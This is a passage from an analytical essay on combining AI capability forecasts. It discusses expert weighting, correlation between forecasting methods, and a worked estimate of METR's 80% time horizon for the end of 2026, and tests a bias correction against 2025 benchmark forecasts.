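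The calculation assumes ten independent questions. If the questions are ten AI benchmarks from one year, and are so correlated that they provide only as much information as two independent questions, the scores become roughly 0.94 and 0.32. The better expert should then get about three times the other's weight, not 900 times. Before using Cooke's method on AI, an analyst should choose test questions from different periods and subjects, or reduce the number of questions in the calculation to the equivalent number of independent ones.

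People have used the method for risks such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. Cooke and his collaborators report that performance weights usually beat equal ones, though in 2008 Clemen found no clear advantage when he tested the weights on questions not used to set them. For AI, the larger difficulty is finding test questions that resemble the real question, since a good record of forecasting next year's benchmark scores may be weak evidence of skill at forecasting the economy of 2040.

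### When agreement is worth less than it seems

Sarma and colleagues observe that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They write that the consistency of this shift "across independent methods strengthens the signal", but add that all the methods have significant limitations.

Whether they are right depends on how independent the methods are. Suppose a shift to earlier dates is twice as likely if AGI is closer than people had thought. Three independent methods that all shifted would multiply the odds that it is closer by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If the correlation between them is 0.7, the three count as only 1.25 independent methods and multiply the odds by about 2.4, only slightly more than the 2 from a single method.

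The methods draw on much of the same evidence. Survey respondents and Metaculus forecasters see the same model releases, and Sarma and colleagues say that prediction markets often move quickly after a release. Many forecasters also rely on METR's chart. According to its time horizons page, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, and until then any forecast based on the affected figures contained the same mistake. The chart's two main trends are not separate evidence either, because METR fits the 50% and 80% horizons with a single two-parameter curve. Better results on very hard tasks can therefore *lower* a model's 80% horizon.

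Sarma and colleagues recognise one such overlap, warning that AI companies' investments and forecasts reinforce each other and so do not provide independent confirmation. But they also cite another RAND publication as an "independent European policy assessment" that reached similar dates after "reviewing the same evidence".

Agreement between groups of forecasters can mean little if they all saw the same starting figure. In the expert panel's forecast of time horizons, the median 80% horizon for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. All three groups had seen a starting figure of 1.5 hours.

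RAND's claim is therefore right, but the agreement adds only a little evidence, and a source that could have come out differently adds more. Naam's figures from real work at OpenAI and Google are valuable, whatever one thinks of his conclusions, because they do not come from METR's tasks and so could have differed from METR's results. They do disagree with METR's chart, which is a reason to widen the range of dates rather than to pick one in the middle.

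### An example: the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026

The same panel question can serve as a worked example. The survey opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The end of the year was 8.4 months away. A forecaster who had both the panel's median and METR's trend on that day could have combined them as follows. (The expert median only became known later, and the bias, error sizes and correlations below are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.)

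With a doubling every seven months, METR's original estimate, the horizon would reach:

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) = 3.4 hours

This is exactly the experts' median, so in effect the panel expected the long-run trend to continue. With a doubling every four months, which was Kokotajlo's estimate in April, the answer is:

1.5 × 2^(8.4/4) = 6.4 hours

This example uses four months because the most recent measurements favoured the faster trend. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January revision, gave a reason to use the slower one. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once a type of training that companies were rapidly expanding made up a large share of their spending on computing power.

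Both answers concern the same quantity on the same date, with the same starting value, so the next step is to correct for bias. If such panels have been too low by one doubling on average, and their record is worth two independent observations, then with k = 2 the correction is half a doubling. This raises the panel's figure from 3.4 to 4.8 hours. The assumed bias of one doubling is close to the AI Digest group's error on revenue, but it doesn't account for the forecasts in the same survey that were almost exact.

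To combine 4.8 and 6.4, it is better to average their logarithms than the hours themselves, because errors in a growing quantity multiply. The irregularity that Nguyen and Fithian found in task difficulty does not matter here, because it lies below 30 minutes. If the panel's typical error is one doubling, the trend's is 0.6 and the two are independent, the panel gets 26%:

4.8^0.26 × 6.4^0.74 ≈ 5.9, or about 6 hours

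Other weights hardly change this result. A plain average of the logarithms gives 5.5 hours, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 6.3 hours. Changing the doubling time from seven months to four matters far more, since it raises the trend's figure from 3.4 to 6.4 hours.

The last step is the range. The formula implies a typical error of 0.51 doublings for the combined forecast, and therefore an 80% range of 3.8 to 9.5 hours. This is too narrow, because the formula leaves out errors that both sources share, such as a change in the trend itself. Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours for the 50% horizon had a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40, which implies a typical error of roughly 0.8 doublings. Adding a shared error of that size gives:

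√(0.51² + 0.8²) = 0.95 doublings

The 80% range becomes 2.6 to 14 hours. It should be wider still for a forecast of what AI can actually do, rather than of METR's published figure. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take people widens the confidence intervals by 14%, before allowing for a systematic error in those times.

METR's next 80% figure, 3 hours and 6 minutes, came on 8 May, only 18 days after the survey opened. METR's November results, as Faisal reports them, imply a much longer 80% horizon by the end of the year. If the 80% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months from May, it would reach about 14 hours by 31 December. Alternatively, dividing November's 50% horizon of about 40 hours by 5.3, the ratio of GPT-5's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon, would give an 80% horizon of about 7.6 hours in November. Naam's reconstruction from other benchmarks gives 26.7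 hours as early as September.

These estimates differ widely, and none is a direct measurement, but all are above 6 hours. So the combined forecast was probably too low, though closer than the panel's 3.4 hours.

Updating the forecast on 8 May would have helped more than any choice of weights. The panel's growth rate, applied to the new starting value for the rest of the year, gives 6.6 hours, and the four-month trend gives 12. With the same weights, the combined forecast is about 10 hours, even without a correction for bias.

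### Where the same correction fails

The AI Digest survey allows a rough test of this correction on forecasts for 2025. For benchmark scores, half a doubling is equivalent to multiplying the odds of the forecast score by √2, or 1.41. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, which is odds of 7.3. Multiplying by 1.41 gives 10.4, or 91%. The best score was 80.9%, so the correction would have increased the error from 7 points to 10.

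| Benchmark | Median forecast | After correction | Result | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 62% | 70% | 82% | 8 points smaller |
| OSWorld | 60% | 68% | 72.6% | 8 points smaller |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 49% | 40.7% | 7 points larger |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 91% | 80.9% | 3 points larger |

Across the four benchmarks, the correction would have reduced the average error only from about 10 points to 9. It would have helped where the forecasters were too cautious and hurt where they were right or too bold. The forecasters had no single bias to correct, even though the same people made all the forecasts for the same year.

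SWE-bench Verified also seemed to have little room left for higher scores. Epoch AI cites analyses suggesting that 5–10% of its questions are flawed. All the models Epoch AI has run on the benchmark have together solved 87% of the problems, so a score of 91% would have required a single model to solve more than all of them combined. Many forecasters had also already allowed for fast progress, so a further correction would have counted the same reasons twice.

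This record supports a smaller correction to the same group's next forecasts. The group's odds for the four benchmarks were too low by about 0.4 of a doubling on average, but the individual errors varied by about one doubling. Even if the four errors were independent, k = 2 would reduce the correction to about a quarter of a doubling, which would raise a forecast of 40% to 44% and one of 88% to just under 90%.
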